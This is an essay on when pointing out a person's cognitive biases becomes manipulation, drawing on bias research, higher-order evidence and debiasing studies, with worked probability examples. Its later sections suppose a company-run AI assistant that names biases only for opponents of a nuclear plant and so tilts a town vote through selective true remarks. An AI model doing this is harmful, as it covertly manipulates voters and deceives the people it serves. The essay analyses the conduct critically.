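# When pointing out a person's cognitive biases becomes manipulation

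## What it means to name a person's bias

A cognitive bias is a systematic tendency to judge or weigh evidence in a way that departs from a standard of good reasoning. Psychologists have described many such tendencies since the 1970s, and people now use the names in everyday arguments, where one person states an opinion and another attributes it to a bias. This reply may help the first person think, but it may also push them towards the other person's view without giving them any reason to hold it. People disagree about when that amounts to manipulation.

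Suppose Dana's town is about to vote on a nearby nuclear power plant, and she plans to vote against it. When she tells an AI assistant this, it replies that she shows availability bias because she remembers the 2011 accident in Fukushima, Japan, so vividly that she overestimates the chance of another. Her neighbor Sam plans to vote for the plant. The assistant could tell him just as accurately that he shows optimism bias and underestimates what might go wrong, but it has pointed out only Dana's bias.

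Both remarks are bias claims, meaning statements that a bias shapes a particular person's view on a particular question. Such a claim goes beyond general findings in psychology. Research may show that people in general overrate dangers they can easily picture, but that alone cannot establish that Dana has done so about this plant.

### What psychologists mean by a bias

Availability bias is the tendency to judge an event more common or likely than it is because examples come easily to mind. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* defines optimism bias as the tendency to overestimate the likelihood of good outcomes and underestimate that of bad ones. *Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998) describes confirmation bias as favoring what one already believes when seeking or interpreting evidence. It could affect both Dana and Sam.

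In *Availability* (1973), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated the first of these by asking 152 people whether each of five letters (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often in the first or third position in English words. All five are more common in the third position, but 105 of the 152 people chose the first for most of the letters. For every letter, the median guess was that it appears twice as often in the first position. People can think of words that begin with K more easily than words with K in the third position, and they mistakenly conclude that there are more of them.

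Anyone can confirm that error by counting the words. Tversky and Kahneman added that most judgements outside the laboratory can't be checked this way. Each recession, surgical operation or divorce is more or less unique, and so is the future of one power plant. They thought the same mechanism operates there too. In an example close to Dana's case, they said that watching a film that vividly portrays an accidental nuclear war makes such a war seem more likely for a while. They thought the true probability of a unique event is unknowable, but that a psychologist who knows which heuristic (rule of thumb) a person is using may still be able to tell whether the estimate is likely to be too high or too low.

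They also held that ease of recall is usually a good guide to frequency, since frequent events are easier to remember than rare ones. Dana could therefore remember Fukushima vividly and still estimate the risk accurately. The label fits her only if the memory has pushed her estimate above what her evidence supports.

The research behind Sam's label is more contested than the research behind Dana's. The Affective Brain Lab's *Prediction and Optimism* describes unrealistic optimism as pervasive across cultures, ages and genders. But *Unrealistic comparative optimism* cites several experiments in which people also overestimated the likelihood of bad outcomes, compared with neutral ones, which is hard to reconcile with a general bias towards optimism. Treating Dana and Sam even-handedly would mean taking this difference in evidence into account.

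The word "bias" itself presents a further difficulty. In his 2022 book on the subject, the philosopher Thomas Kelly treats bias as a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Bias* reports that he distinguishes a neutral use of the word, as when a coin is biased, from a negative one, as when a judge is. The reviewer thinks Kelly's account is too broad, citing a basketball referee who keeps calling one type of foul on the wrong player but makes the mistake equally often for both teams. The referee is systematically wrong, but most people would call him incompetent rather than biased because he favours nobody.

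In psychology, "bias" covers errors like the referee's. Someone who misjudges where the letter K falls in words has no stake in the answer. But in ordinary speech, calling a voter biased suggests that she took sides before looking at the evidence. Dana may well hear the remark that way, even if the speaker meant only that vivid events tend to distort estimates.

### How the vocabulary spread

The research began in 1969, when Kahneman invited Tversky to speak at a seminar he was teaching in Jerusalem. Their *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), published in *Science*, described availability and two other heuristics: judging by resemblance to a type, and adjusting a number up or down from a starting point. The article presented all three as methods that take little effort and usually work, but lead to predictable errors. By 1983, more than 420 publications had cited it. Tversky and Kahneman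 (1983) wrote in *This Week's Citation Classic* that they were pleasantly surprised by how many readers it had found outside psychology, including economists and students of public policy.

In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman attributed much of this success to the fact that he and Tversky had printed the questions they put to their subjects, so readers could try them. The two had not thought this important at the time. One question was whether Steve, a shy and tidy man with a passion for detail, is more likely to be a librarian or a farmer. Most people think of a librarian, and few consider that the United States has more than 20 male farmers for every male librarian. A reader learns about the bias by making this mistake and then seeing the figures that expose it, whereas Dana is given the name of a bias without any figures.

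Kahneman's international bestseller *Thinking, Fast and Slow* explicitly aimed to spread the vocabulary of cognitive biases. He wanted to give people better words for discussing other people's judgements around the office watercooler, much as a medical student learns the names of diseases. He chose gossip deliberately because, he observed, labelling other people's mistakes is easier and more enjoyable than recognising one's own, and the prospect of intelligent gossip gives people a strong motive to examine themselves. The popular version of the idea was therefore meant from the start to be applied to others first and to oneself later.

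### Evidence about the question and evidence about the reasoner

Someone challenging an opinion can offer two kinds of evidence. Evidence about the question consists of facts and arguments about whether the disputed claim is true. In Dana's case, that would include the reactor's design, the accident record of similar plants, the local flood risk, and the harm from whatever else would supply the electricity. Evidence about the reasoner, which philosophers call higher-order evidence, concerns how reliable someone's judgement is.

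The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* uses the stock example of a pilot named Aisha. Flying a small unpressurised aircraft, she works out from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii, and her readings strongly support that answer. Then she looks at her altitude and realises that she is at risk of hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that damages reasoning while leaving the person feeling clear-headed. She knows that pilots at this height get such calculations right only half the time. Her altitude is therefore a reason to distrust her arithmetic, though it is not evidence about how much fuel is in the tank. The entry lists bias and fatigue as more mundane sources of the same kind of evidence.

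One way to recognise such evidence is that it doesn't matter to someone who reached their view independently. A second person reading the same dials on the ground has no reason to doubt the answer just because Aisha may be short of oxygen. A neighbour who has formed a view of the plant from the engineering reports learns nothing about the plant on hearing that Dana keeps thinking about Fukushima. The assistant's remark is evidence only about Dana, and if it is true, it gives her a reason to trust her own estimate less.

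Dana can at least tell from the named bias which way to correct, whereas Aisha can't tell that from her altimeter. In *Higher-Order Evidence*, the philosopher David Christensen (2010) imagines learning that he has been systematically too optimistic in his weather predictions. He ought then to become less confident of sunshine tomorrow, although one might balk at calling facts about his temperament "evidence about the weather". Similarly, if availability has inflated Dana's sense of the danger, she should lower it.

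Dana still doesn't know how far to lower her estimate. Aisha has a measured failure rate for pilots at her altitude, but nobody has measured anything similar for Dana. *Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973), an early version of the 1974 article, uses a comparison with eyesight that illustrates the problem. On a very clear day a hilltop looks nearer than it is, and a walker who knows this can allow for a longer climb, but only a map will give the distance. A lower estimate also doesn't settle how Dana should vote. She might still think the remaining risk is too high for a town of that size, or object to the cost of the plant, and the remark about her memory doesn't address either objection.

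Philosophers disagree about what a person should do with evidence of this kind. Many hold that Aisha must become less sure of reaching Hawaii, since flying on regardless would be reckless. Others answer that her gauges support the conclusion as strongly as before, and that her oxygen supply is irrelevant to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an odd consequence of the first view, which is that Aisha has to set her calculation aside even though it is correct and still in front of her. She cannot argue that she must be immune to hypoxia because she got the right answer, since whether she got the right answer is what is in doubt.

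In everyday cases, a person whose judgment is questioned can usually check it again. Christensen describes a hospital doctor who has just made a diagnosis when a nurse points out that he has been awake for 36 hours. He becomes less confident in the diagnosis until he can recheck it carefully. The nurse's remark is useful even though she has said nothing about the patient's illness, because the doctor can re-examine the symptoms or ask a colleague. Similarly, what Dana could do with the assistant's remark depends on whether she has anything to recheck her estimate against.

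The two kinds of evidence often come mixed together. *Recent Work on Higher-Order Evidence* notes that a single consideration can be both, and gives the example of a detective's assistant who says that the evidence points to the butler. This bears on whether the detective has read the evidence correctly. It may also bear on the butler's guilt, since the assistant might not have said it without believing that the butler did it. Fukushima also provides both kinds of evidence in Dana's case. The reactor meltdowns are evidence about the question, and a fair discussion of the plant has to include them, while how easily she recalls the pictures is evidence about her. A speaker who attributes her concern entirely to availability bias may lead her to ignore the accident altogether, when she only needed to give it less weight.

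### Persuasion, coercion and manipulation

Rational persuasion influences a person by giving them reasons they can inspect and reject. Coercion works by force, or by threats and other incentives so strong that no one could reasonably expect the person to resist. Manipulation is influence that is neither of these and that people usually consider wrong.

That last definition is rough, and philosophers do not agree on a better one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) surveys accounts that tie manipulation to bypassing reason, to trickery or to pressure, along with the view that no definition will cover every case. Part of the difficulty is that much harmless influence is neither persuasion nor coercion. For example, a candidate who dresses up for a job interview hopes to make an impression that one day's clothes can hardly justify, but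 it would be odd to call this manipulation.

The entry opens with ten tactics that Irving might use on Tonya after his reasons fail to persuade her. He might nag her, make her feel guilty, or make her doubt her own judgement so that she will rely on his advice. Telling someone she is biased can create the same self-doubt, whether or not the speaker intends it. But the claim can equally be a reason that she inspects and rejects. Dana can ask herself whether Fukushima is really what moves her, and conclude that it isn't. The remark is hard to classify as either a reason or manipulation because it gives her something to examine about herself but nothing about the plant.

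### Three views of the practice

One view is that naming a bias is honest help, because it tells people something true about their own thinking that they would struggle to notice unaided. Another is that someone can manipulate a person by naming their bias, even if everything they say is true. A third is that a person's psychology should stay out of the argument, so anyone who thinks Dana is wrong about the plant should discuss the plant with her.

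Some of the disagreement is about how anyone can know that a particular person is biased. The speaker has the same kind of mind as the hearer, and people see biases in others more readily than in themselves. The philosophers Mugg and Khalidi ask how those who attribute bias to others can be sure that they are not biased themselves. The views also differ on how people respond to such a remark. Dana might go back and check her estimate, take offence and hold to it more firmly, or simply give way.

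Who is speaking also matters. A friend who brings up Fukushima influences one vote, and Dana probably knows which way the friend leans. An AI assistant may be talking to half the town. If it mentioned availability bias to opponents of the plant but never mentioned optimism bias to supporters, it could tilt the vote without saying anything false, and nobody would see the pattern from a single conversation.

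## The view that naming a bias helps a person reason

People who see a bias claim as honest help argue that Dana would struggle to spot a bias on her own. A memory that inflates her estimate of the danger feels the same to her as one that informs it, so if availability bias is at work, she will probably need someone else to tell her. In their view, the assistant did for Dana what the nurse did for the sleepless doctor, and it left her to decide what to do.

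### Why a rational person would want to know

Christensen uses a thought experiment to argue for wanting such facts. Volunteers solve simple logic puzzles after taking a drug that severely impairs reasoning in 80% of people but leaves them feeling normal. Each new volunteer first watches videos of earlier ones defending absurd answers with complete confidence. Before handing out any pills, the experimenters ask one volunteer what must be true if all bulls are fierce and Ferdinand is not a fierce bull. The volunteer correctly and very confidently answers that Ferdinand is not a bull, and the experimenters then reveal that they had already put the drug in the volunteer's coffee.

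Christensen thinks the volunteer should now be far less sure, even if he is one of the lucky 20% and his reasoning was flawless. He asks anyone who disagrees to consider whether it would be reasonable to bet heavily on the answer. He also asks whether, if the puzzle were about the dose of a drug for a critically ill patient, it would be acceptable to write the prescription without having someone else check it.

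The news about the coffee, like the pilot's altitude, matters only to the person it concerns. To show how unusual this is, Christensen compares two things a juror might learn after seeing overwhelming evidence that a man called Jocko is a murderer. If she learns that Jocko has an identical twin who fits the evidence equally well, the case against him is weaker for everybody. If she learns instead that someone has slipped her a drug that distorts her sense of what explains what, the case is as strong as ever, but she can no longer trust herself to weigh it. Christensen says she has to "bracket" her reasons, which means keeping them in mind without giving them their full weight. In an interview with the philosophy website 3:16 AM, he called this kind of information "a weird, indirect sort of evidence".

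A volunteer who is immune to the drug has to set aside a correct answer, as the pilot Aisha does. Dana runs the same risk. If she had weighed Fukushima correctly, taking the assistant's remark seriously will make her estimate worse.

Dana may be able to check, though. Christensen considers a scientist who learns that someone drugged her at breakfast, but who remembers what she thought the day before. He allows that if she could be certain of that memory, it might be enough to restore her confidence. Dana would be in a similar position if she had written down an estimate of the danger from reactors before March 2011 and could compare it with her estimate now. The accident is evidence about reactors, so some rise would be justified, but an enormous one would suggest that the assistant had a point.

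### How far the news should move her

Suppose Dana starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the plant is unsafe, then studies the matter and concludes that it is. Her conclusion is evidence that the plant is unsafe only if she would reach it more often about an unsafe plant than about a safe one. Suppose that when her judgement is sound, she calls 80% of unsafe plants and 20% of safe plants unsafe, and that when availability bias distorts it, the figures are 90% and 60%. The bias then makes her slightly more likely to recognise an unsafe plant but much more likely to call a safe one unsafe.

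It is easiest to picture her judging 200 plants, half of them unsafe.

| Dana's judgement | Says "unsafe" of 100 unsafe plants | Says "unsafe" of 100 safe plants | How often "unsafe" is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 80 | 20 | 80 times in 100, or 80% |
| Biased | 90 | 60 | 90 times in 150, or 60% |

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given evidence, gives the same answers. For the biased case, the calculation is 0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6.

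If Dana took her judgement to be sound and now learns that it is biased, she should therefore lower her confidence that the plant is unsafe from 80% to 60%. This takes away 20 of the 30 points she had gained by studying the plant. The discovery removes some of the support for her view without adding any to Sam's, though it may feel as if it favours him because the chance she gives to the plant being safe has doubled from 20% to 40%. That is still lower than the 50% she gave it before she studied the plant.

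A worse bias wouldn't change that. If Dana would have called every plant unsafe, her verdict would carry no information, and she would go back to 50%. A bias could push her below 50% only if it made her say "unsafe" more often about safe plants than about unsafe ones, and there is no reason to think vivid memories of Fukushima do that. Anyone who wants her to conclude that the plant is probably safe therefore has to give her evidence about the plant itself.

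The direction of the bias also matters. Suppose Dana had studied the plant and called it safe in spite of her memories. On the figures above, her biased judgement clears 10 of the 100 unsafe plants and 40 of the 100 safe ones, so a verdict of "safe" would be right 40 times in 50, or 80% of the time, the same as with sound judgement. With these numbers, a bias towards alarm makes her verdict of "unsafe" less reliable but doesn't change how far she can trust a verdict of "safe". A speaker who tells her which way she leans therefore gives her more useful information than one who says only that she is biased.

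Dana may doubt the claim. If she thinks there is an even chance that the bias affects her, the two sets of figures average 85% and 40%, and her estimate should be 85 in 125, or 68%. An uncertain claim about bias can still be worth hearing, but how much she should change her estimate depends on how likely the claim is to be true.

### Openness and the duty to give counsel

Defenders of the practice can add that the assistant spoke openly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an especially influential account by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defines manipulation as hidden influence, which works in ways people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. By that definition, a remark that draws Dana's attention to the influence of her own memories is close to the opposite of manipulation. If a campaign leaflet had put the wrecked reactors on its cover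 to exploit availability bias, telling her about the bias would help her resist the leaflet's influence.

This defence depends on defining manipulation as hidden influence. One objection in the encyclopedia is that nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips are hard to miss, yet people commonly count them as manipulation. Saying something to Dana's face rules out influencing her in a hidden way, but it could still wrong her in other ways.

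Keeping quiet can also be a fault. In *Manipulativeness*, the philosopher Marcia Baron (2003) applies Aristotle's model of virtue as a mean between two extremes. She treats manipulativeness as an excess in how much one tries to influence others, and also in how, when, whom and for what ends. The opposite vice is holding back advice that might help, or not trying to stop someone from doing something very dangerous, as when a host lets a guest drive home drunk. On this account, a friend who saw that frightening pictures were distorting Dana's judgement, but kept quiet to avoid awkwardness, would be failing her.

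The comparison with the drunk guest makes the bias claim look somewhat stronger than it is. The host can see that the guest is drunk and knows how drink affects driving, whereas the friend is guessing at what goes on in Dana's head. Baron's scale also covers when and how to influence someone, and both differ between a quiet word to Dana a week before the vote and the same sentence announced at a crowded town meeting. A duty to offer useful counsel doesn't settle what the counsel should be about, so the friend could meet it by showing Dana the accident record of similar plants without mentioning her psychology.

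The encyclopedia raises a different difficulty for Baron's approach. Someone may keep pressing good arguments on a person who has every right to decide alone and has made clear that the arguments are unwelcome. That is too much influence, but it doesn't seem to be manipulation, so a scale from too little influence to too much can't by itself identify manipulation. Someone who defends pointing out biases can accept this, because their argument relies only on the other end of the scale, where saying nothing is a failing.

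### Building a skill or steering a choice

A remark about bias might improve how Dana thinks or merely change how she votes. The psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff (2017) draw a similar distinction between "boosts" and "nudges". A nudge changes how a choice is set up so that people predictably choose differently, while leaving every option open and the financial incentives much the same. An employer who enrols staff in a pension plan unless they opt out is nudging them, and relies on many people doing nothing. A boost builds a competence, such as understanding medical statistics or keeping simple accounts, and leaves people to use it for their own ends.

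Defenders of naming a bias can draw on two features of boosts. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff require the aim of a boost to be plain to the person who receives it, who can then decline. They also suggest testing an intervention by removing it. When an employer stops enrolling people automatically, behaviour should return to what it was, but a skill that someone has acquired through a boost should last.

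*Boosting* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2025), a review of the approach, gives an example that uses the same method as the table of Dana's verdicts. In a clinic, 10% of walk-in patients have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Certain symptoms appear in 80% of patients with sepsis and 10% of those without it. People struggle to work out from these percentages how likely a patient with the symptoms is to have sepsis. Training teaches them to imagine 100 patients. Ten have sepsis, and eight of those show the symptoms. Nine of the other 90 show them too, so 8 of the 17 patients with symptoms, or 47%, have sepsis. Someone who has learned this method can use it with other numbers and check the arithmetic of anyone trying to persuade them.

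The assistant's remark to Dana, "That is availability bias", is a different sort of help. Herzog and Hertwig say that boosts focus on knowing how to do something. They contrast telling people not to trust everything online with teaching them to look up what others say about a source. They allow that a bare fact can be valuable, since knowing the less familiar symptoms of a heart attack may save a life. But they also describe "educative nudges", which are mostly warnings, reminders and disclosures, and the assistant's remark resembles a warning more than a lesson. It would be closer to a boost if it came with a procedure, such as guessing how many serious accidents nuclear power has had and then looking up the number. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff would call that a short-term boost if it helped Dana only with this plant, and a long-term one if she went on to do the same with air travel or vaccines.

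It is somewhat ironic to defend bias labels with this framework, because its developers created it partly because they think research on biases paints too gloomy a picture of human judgement. Herzog and Hertwig point out that the classic experiments mostly used short written scenarios with little practice or feedback, and that earlier studies, which provided both, had reached much more favourable conclusions about people's judgement. They also cite evidence that rules of thumb sometimes beat more elaborate methods when information is scarce. A person who accepts this will favour teaching people skills, but will also be slower to assume that Dana's rule of thumb has misled her.

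### Asking people to consider the opposite

*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984), one of the oldest studies of how to reduce bias, compares two things a speaker might say. Lord and colleagues suspected that many errors of social judgement come from failing to think about possibilities that conflict with one's current beliefs. They ran two experiments with about 150 people, one on how people take in new evidence about social issues on which they already have opinions, and the other on how people test an impression of someone's personality. They got some participants to consider the opposite, either by instructing them to do so or by giving them materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. They told others to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

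In both experiments, considering the opposite reduced bias more than the appeal to fairness did. This supports remarks that prompt a person to consider the opposite, and counts somewhat against remarks that only name a bias. An appeal to be unbiased gives people a goal but no method for reaching it. Naming a bias also gives them no method, although it does identify the error to look for. Lord and colleagues did not test the effect of telling a person that they are showing a specific bias.

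Later results vary. In *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task* (Branchini, Bianchi and Burro, 2025), participants saw three numbers and tried to discover the rule behind them by proposing sets of their own. People tend to propose sets that fit their first guess. A simple prompt to think in opposites improved performance.

The effect was smaller and less consistent in *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, which tested the technique against anchoring, the pull of a number one has already seen. Among participants who started from a high number, those who considered the opposite gave a supplier an average of 5.75 for cost and put their chance of using it again at 68%, compared with 6.21 and 74% for those who did not. Both differences were about a third of a standard deviation and were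 statistically significant at the usual threshold only on a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. Considering the opposite barely changed the scores for service.

Even where the technique works, it may do so only by making people's opinions less extreme. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, a review, describes the possible explanation that people who have imagined the opposite outcome settle on a judgement between the two. Another is that the exercise makes them feel uncertain, so they move towards the middle. Either would help a person whose opinion was too extreme, but it would also weaken a confident opinion that the evidence supports. If the plant is dangerous and Dana has judged it well, a prompt that moves her towards 50% makes her less accurate.

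### Training people before they need it

Training has produced larger effects. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) describes experiments in which people had a single session with either a computer game or a video designed to reduce several biases. The games cut bias by at least 32% immediately and at least 24% two months later, while the videos cut it by at least 19% both times. The improvement carried over to problems in other contexts and to formats the training had not covered.

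*Evidence That Training Can Improve Decision Making* (Morewedge, 2019), a later summary of the laboratory experiments, reports a total of 1,076 participants, who each had one session of 30 to 90 minutes on three of six biases. The six include confirmation bias, anchoring and the bias blind spot, the tendency to see biases in others more readily than in oneself. They don't include availability bias, which the assistant attributed to Dana.

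*How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?* describes a short online training in which people answer three questions, each designed to expose a different bias, and then see the correct answers with an explanation. Like Kahneman and Tversky's readers with the librarian and the farmer, they make the mistake before they learn its name. Afterwards they summarise in writing what they have learned. The training raised their scores on a test of questions with a tempting wrong answer, but that doesn't show they would better estimate what a reactor might do.

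The best evidence that training works outside the laboratory comes from business students in France. Sellier (2019), with Irene Scopelliti and Carey Morewedge, gave students at HEC Paris one of the games, aimed at confirmation bias. Players were warned about the bias, learned which way it skews judgment and practiced with personal feedback. For a course, the students also had to solve a case about a racing team deciding whether to compete. The Association for Psychological Science's *Debiasing Your Decisions* explains that the story and the prize money tempt the reader to race, although the data in the case show that the engine will almost certainly fail.

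*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* studied 290 students from three graduate programmes who played a debiasing game and solved a case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. The timetable determined which they did first, and nobody told them that the two were connected. The paper reports that students who played the game first were 19% less likely to choose the inferior option in the case, which was to race. The Association for Psychological Science puts the figure at 29%. Both could be right if the smaller number counts percentage points and about 65% of untrained students chose to race. Either way, the effect is substantial for a single session.

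The students' written answers suggest why the training worked. An earlier version of the paper, *Debiasing Training Transfers to the Field*, attributes the better decisions to a drop in confirmatory hypothesis testing, which means looking for reasons to go ahead with the option one already prefers. In an account on PsyPost, the researchers note that trained students chose the best solution more often, so the training had not simply made them distrust useful rules of thumb. They also caution that this was one field experiment and needs repeating elsewhere.

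In the game, the students practised spotting a general error, and nothing they learned was about cars. The people who trained them had no interest in whether the imaginary team raced, and nobody told a student that a particular answer came from confirmation bias. The case also had a better answer, which the students could find in the data they were given. Dana has had no such practice, she hears the remark during a dispute about the decision she is making, and she may have no data that would settle it.

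### Knowing about a bias and correcting for it

In *Critical Thinking Education and Debiasing*, Kenyon and Beaulac (2014) question an assumption behind many textbooks that students who learn the names and definitions of biases will become less biased. On their reading of the research, teaching people facts about biases doesn't reliably help on its own. They draw on work by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff on hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that one had seen it coming. It helped little to explain the bias to people and ask them to avoid it, to give them a reason to care about accuracy, or to have them diagnose the bias in others before turning to themselves. The last of these results counts against Kahneman's hope that gossip about other people's errors would lead people to examine their own.

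Kenyon and Beaulac explain the failures partly by the bias blind spot. Dana can accept that people overrate vivid dangers, and that she often does too, while feeling sure that she hasn't this time. Another explanation is that people who try to correct themselves may wrongly believe they have succeeded. Thinking the case over again gives the bias more thoughts to distort, and a person who has asked "Am I being fair?" and answered yes may hold the opinion more firmly than before. After hearing from the assistant, Dana could reflect sincerely for ten minutes, remember more about Fukushima, and come away even surer that she had been right all along.

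They also cite psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke's model of what it takes to correct a judgement. People have to be aware of the unwanted influence, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and have enough control over their response to adjust it. Dana doesn't learn the size of the influence from the assistant's remark, and in the worked example the size made the difference between staying at 80% and dropping to 60%.

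The training experiments do not clearly contradict this. The games outperformed the videos, but they gave people practice and feedback, which lists of definitions do not. Still, the videos had an effect that lasted two months, so instruction without play can do more than Kenyon and Beaulac's argument suggests. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, an experiment from 2023, also found that teaching people about a bias helped, in this case the tendency to keep believing something after the evidence for it has been discredited. The belief in question rested on a study that the researchers then admitted inventing. The participants therefore knew that their evidence was worthless, whereas Dana's evidence about reactor accidents is real and she has to decide how much of it to discount.

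Kenyon and Beaulac think considering alternatives is the most effective single technique, but that people rarely manage to use it on themselves. Those who most need it may be unwilling or unable to think of a plausible alternative. Participants in the experiments had someone to guide them. This is a good argument for outside help, because a friend or an AI assistant could guide Dana at the moment she needs it. But the help would pass Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff's test of a lasting boost only if she still considered alternatives when the guide was absent.

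*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) reports a four-week study of 67 people in the United States and Britain. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether four headlines with pictures were real or fake, then discussed them with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The chatbot used web searches and argued for the correct answer. Participants then judged new items without help. Talking to the chatbot raised accuracy on the discussed items by about 21 percentage points. But accuracy on the new items was 15.3 points lower in the final session than in the first, almost entirely because people failed to spot the fakes.

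It is uncertain how much harm this shows. Everyone in the study used the chatbot, so there was no comparison group, and the researchers think tiredness within a session may account for some of the drop. Participants' accuracy on items they judged at the start of each session, before any help, fell by only 6.8 points over the four weeks, which could be chance. The better-supported finding is that three sessions of effective correction left no sign of a lasting skill. The chatbot also gave people evidence about the question rather than naming their biases, so we can't infer from the result how well naming biases would have worked. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people who change their minds in conversation have learned to reason better.

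The same data hint that guiding questions might work better. People whose conversations included more of them tended to be more accurate before receiving help (a correlation of 0.46), while those whose chatbot gave away the answer at the start tended to be less accurate (−0.31). Rani and colleagues examined many such strategies and did not assign people to them, so better judges may simply have drawn more questions out of the chatbot. The pattern does fit the results on games and videos, where people improved more when they had to do some of the work.

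### Training, prompts and labels

Naming a bias as honest help can therefore mean several different acts, and some deserve more confidence than others. General training has the best support. It happens before a dispute, so the trainer doesn't need to know which side a person will take, and the same lesson on availability and optimism would serve both Dana and Sam. Its effects lasted at least two months in the experiments with games and videos, and in the business school study it affected a decision that the students had no reason to connect with their training.

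Evidence also supports asking people to consider the opposite, though the effects are less consistent and it may sometimes work by making people more moderate rather than more accurate. It is especially useful in conversation because the speaker doesn't have to diagnose anyone. An assistant could ask Dana what she would expect to find if the plant were safe, and ask Sam what he would expect to find if it were not. Both can answer without accepting that their thinking is flawed.

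Christensen's reasoning supports naming a person's bias in the middle of an argument only if the label is true and the person can act on it. None of the trials described here tested labels used this way. People may react defensively to them, and a speaker who labels only one side's bias can mislead without saying anything false. Someone who still wants to tell Dana about availability bias can make the remark more useful by adding which way the bias would push her estimate and how she could check it. She could write down how often she thinks a reactor like the one proposed has a serious accident, then compare her guess with the record. If the guess is close, she has good reason to disregard the label.

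## The view that a true remark about a bias can manipulate

A doctor can manipulate a patient with an accurate statistic. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, imagines a ninety-year-old woman who insists on an expensive treatment that her doctor considers futile and has no intention of providing. He tells her that 10% of patients do not survive it, rather than that 90% do, because he knows the first wording will put her off. She decides the treatment is too risky and stays on good terms with him.

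Some people see bias claims the same way. They can accept that Dana shows availability bias and still object to why the speaker mentioned it, or to what the speaker left out. Comparing two assistants that send Dana the same sentence shows when the objection holds. One is even-handed and also tells Sam about his optimism bias. The other comes from the company that will run the plant, and the company has set it to point out biases only to opponents.

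### What a one-sided remark does to a listener

Lena, a third neighbour, has no opinion about the plant and considers Dana and Sam equally good judges. They have studied it separately, and Dana calls it unsafe while Sam calls it safe. On the earlier figures for sound judgement, Dana had an 80% chance of calling the plant unsafe if it is unsafe and a 20% chance if it is safe, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4. Sam's verdict has the same ratio in the other direction, so the two cancel out and Lena starts with a 50% estimate that the plant is unsafe.

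The company's assistant now tells Lena about Dana's availability bias. With that bias, the figures are 90% and 60%, so Dana's ratio falls to 1.5. Sam's is still 4, so the odds that the plant is safe become 4 to 1.5, a probability of about 73%. If somebody then tells Lena that optimism has reduced Sam's ratio to 1.5 as well, her probability returns to 50%.

The same result comes from picturing 200 plants, half of them unsafe, and counting those that Dana would call unsafe and Sam would call safe.

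| Biases Lena knows about | Unsafe plants on which they disagree this way | Safe plants on which they disagree this way | Chance that the plant is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 16 | 50% |
| Dana's only | 18 | 48 | 73% |
| Dana's and Sam's | 54 | 54 | 50% |

Lena has learned nothing about the plant from the remark, yet it has shifted her belief as much as a good inspection report would if safe plants received such reports 2.7 times as often as unsafe ones. When Dana considered only her own verdict, learning of her bias could lower her confidence in it, but not below 50%. Lena also has Sam's verdict, which carries relatively more weight once she discounts Dana's.

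If Sam's judgement is sound, 73% is the right figure and the remark helped Lena reach it. If he is biased too, the true remark has left her 23 points too confident, entirely because it omitted his bias. The effect grows with the number of people. With three opponents and three supporters, discounting only the opponents would take Lena to about 95%. The real shift would probably be smaller, because that figure assumes all six formed their views independently, and neighbours who read the same newspaper have not.

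### Influence that the target cannot see

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence and applies the definition to information technology. On this definition, the company is manipulating Dana even though its assistant tells her openly that she is biased. She can't see that the assistant never says anything similar to supporters, and she could find out only by comparing her conversation with Sam's. The even-handed assistant is not manipulating her on this definition.

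Apart from the familiar objection about guilt trips and nagging, Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, sees a problem with Susser and colleagues' definition, which holds that manipulation succeeds only if the target remains unaware of it. By that definition, if Dana and Sam happened to compare screens, the company would no longer have manipulated her, although it would have done exactly the same thing. Klenk thinks that what the manipulator does should settle the matter, rather than how alert the victim is. He also worries about the policies the definition encourages, because it suggests that educating the public could eliminate manipulation, which takes attention away from the people who practise it.

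### Reasons used as levers

Gorin is more interested in how speakers choose their reasons. In his view, manipulators choose reasons for their effect rather than for how well they support the conclusion, so they will use a good reason whenever it works best. He describes a presidential candidate who cares only about greenhouse gases. She knows she can't win on that issue, so she finds out which other policies are popular and argues persuasively for them. Once elected, she pursues the climate measures that most of her voters oppose. Gorin adds that the popular policies may even have been the right ones. In that case, her voters acted on good reasons, but he still thinks she manipulated them.

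The company treats Dana in much the same way. Her bias gives her a good reason to lower her estimate, but the company mentions it because doing so changes votes, and would have said something else if that had changed more votes.

The philosopher Massimo Renzo, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines manipulation more narrowly. He says a manipulator deliberately interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she does the wrong thing or does the right thing for the wrong reason. If the company believes that Dana overestimates the danger and expects her to correct her estimate by the right amount, its remark helps her respond to her reasons, however much the company hopes to gain. Gorin and Renzo both tie manipulation to reasons, but they could disagree about whether this company manipulates Dana.

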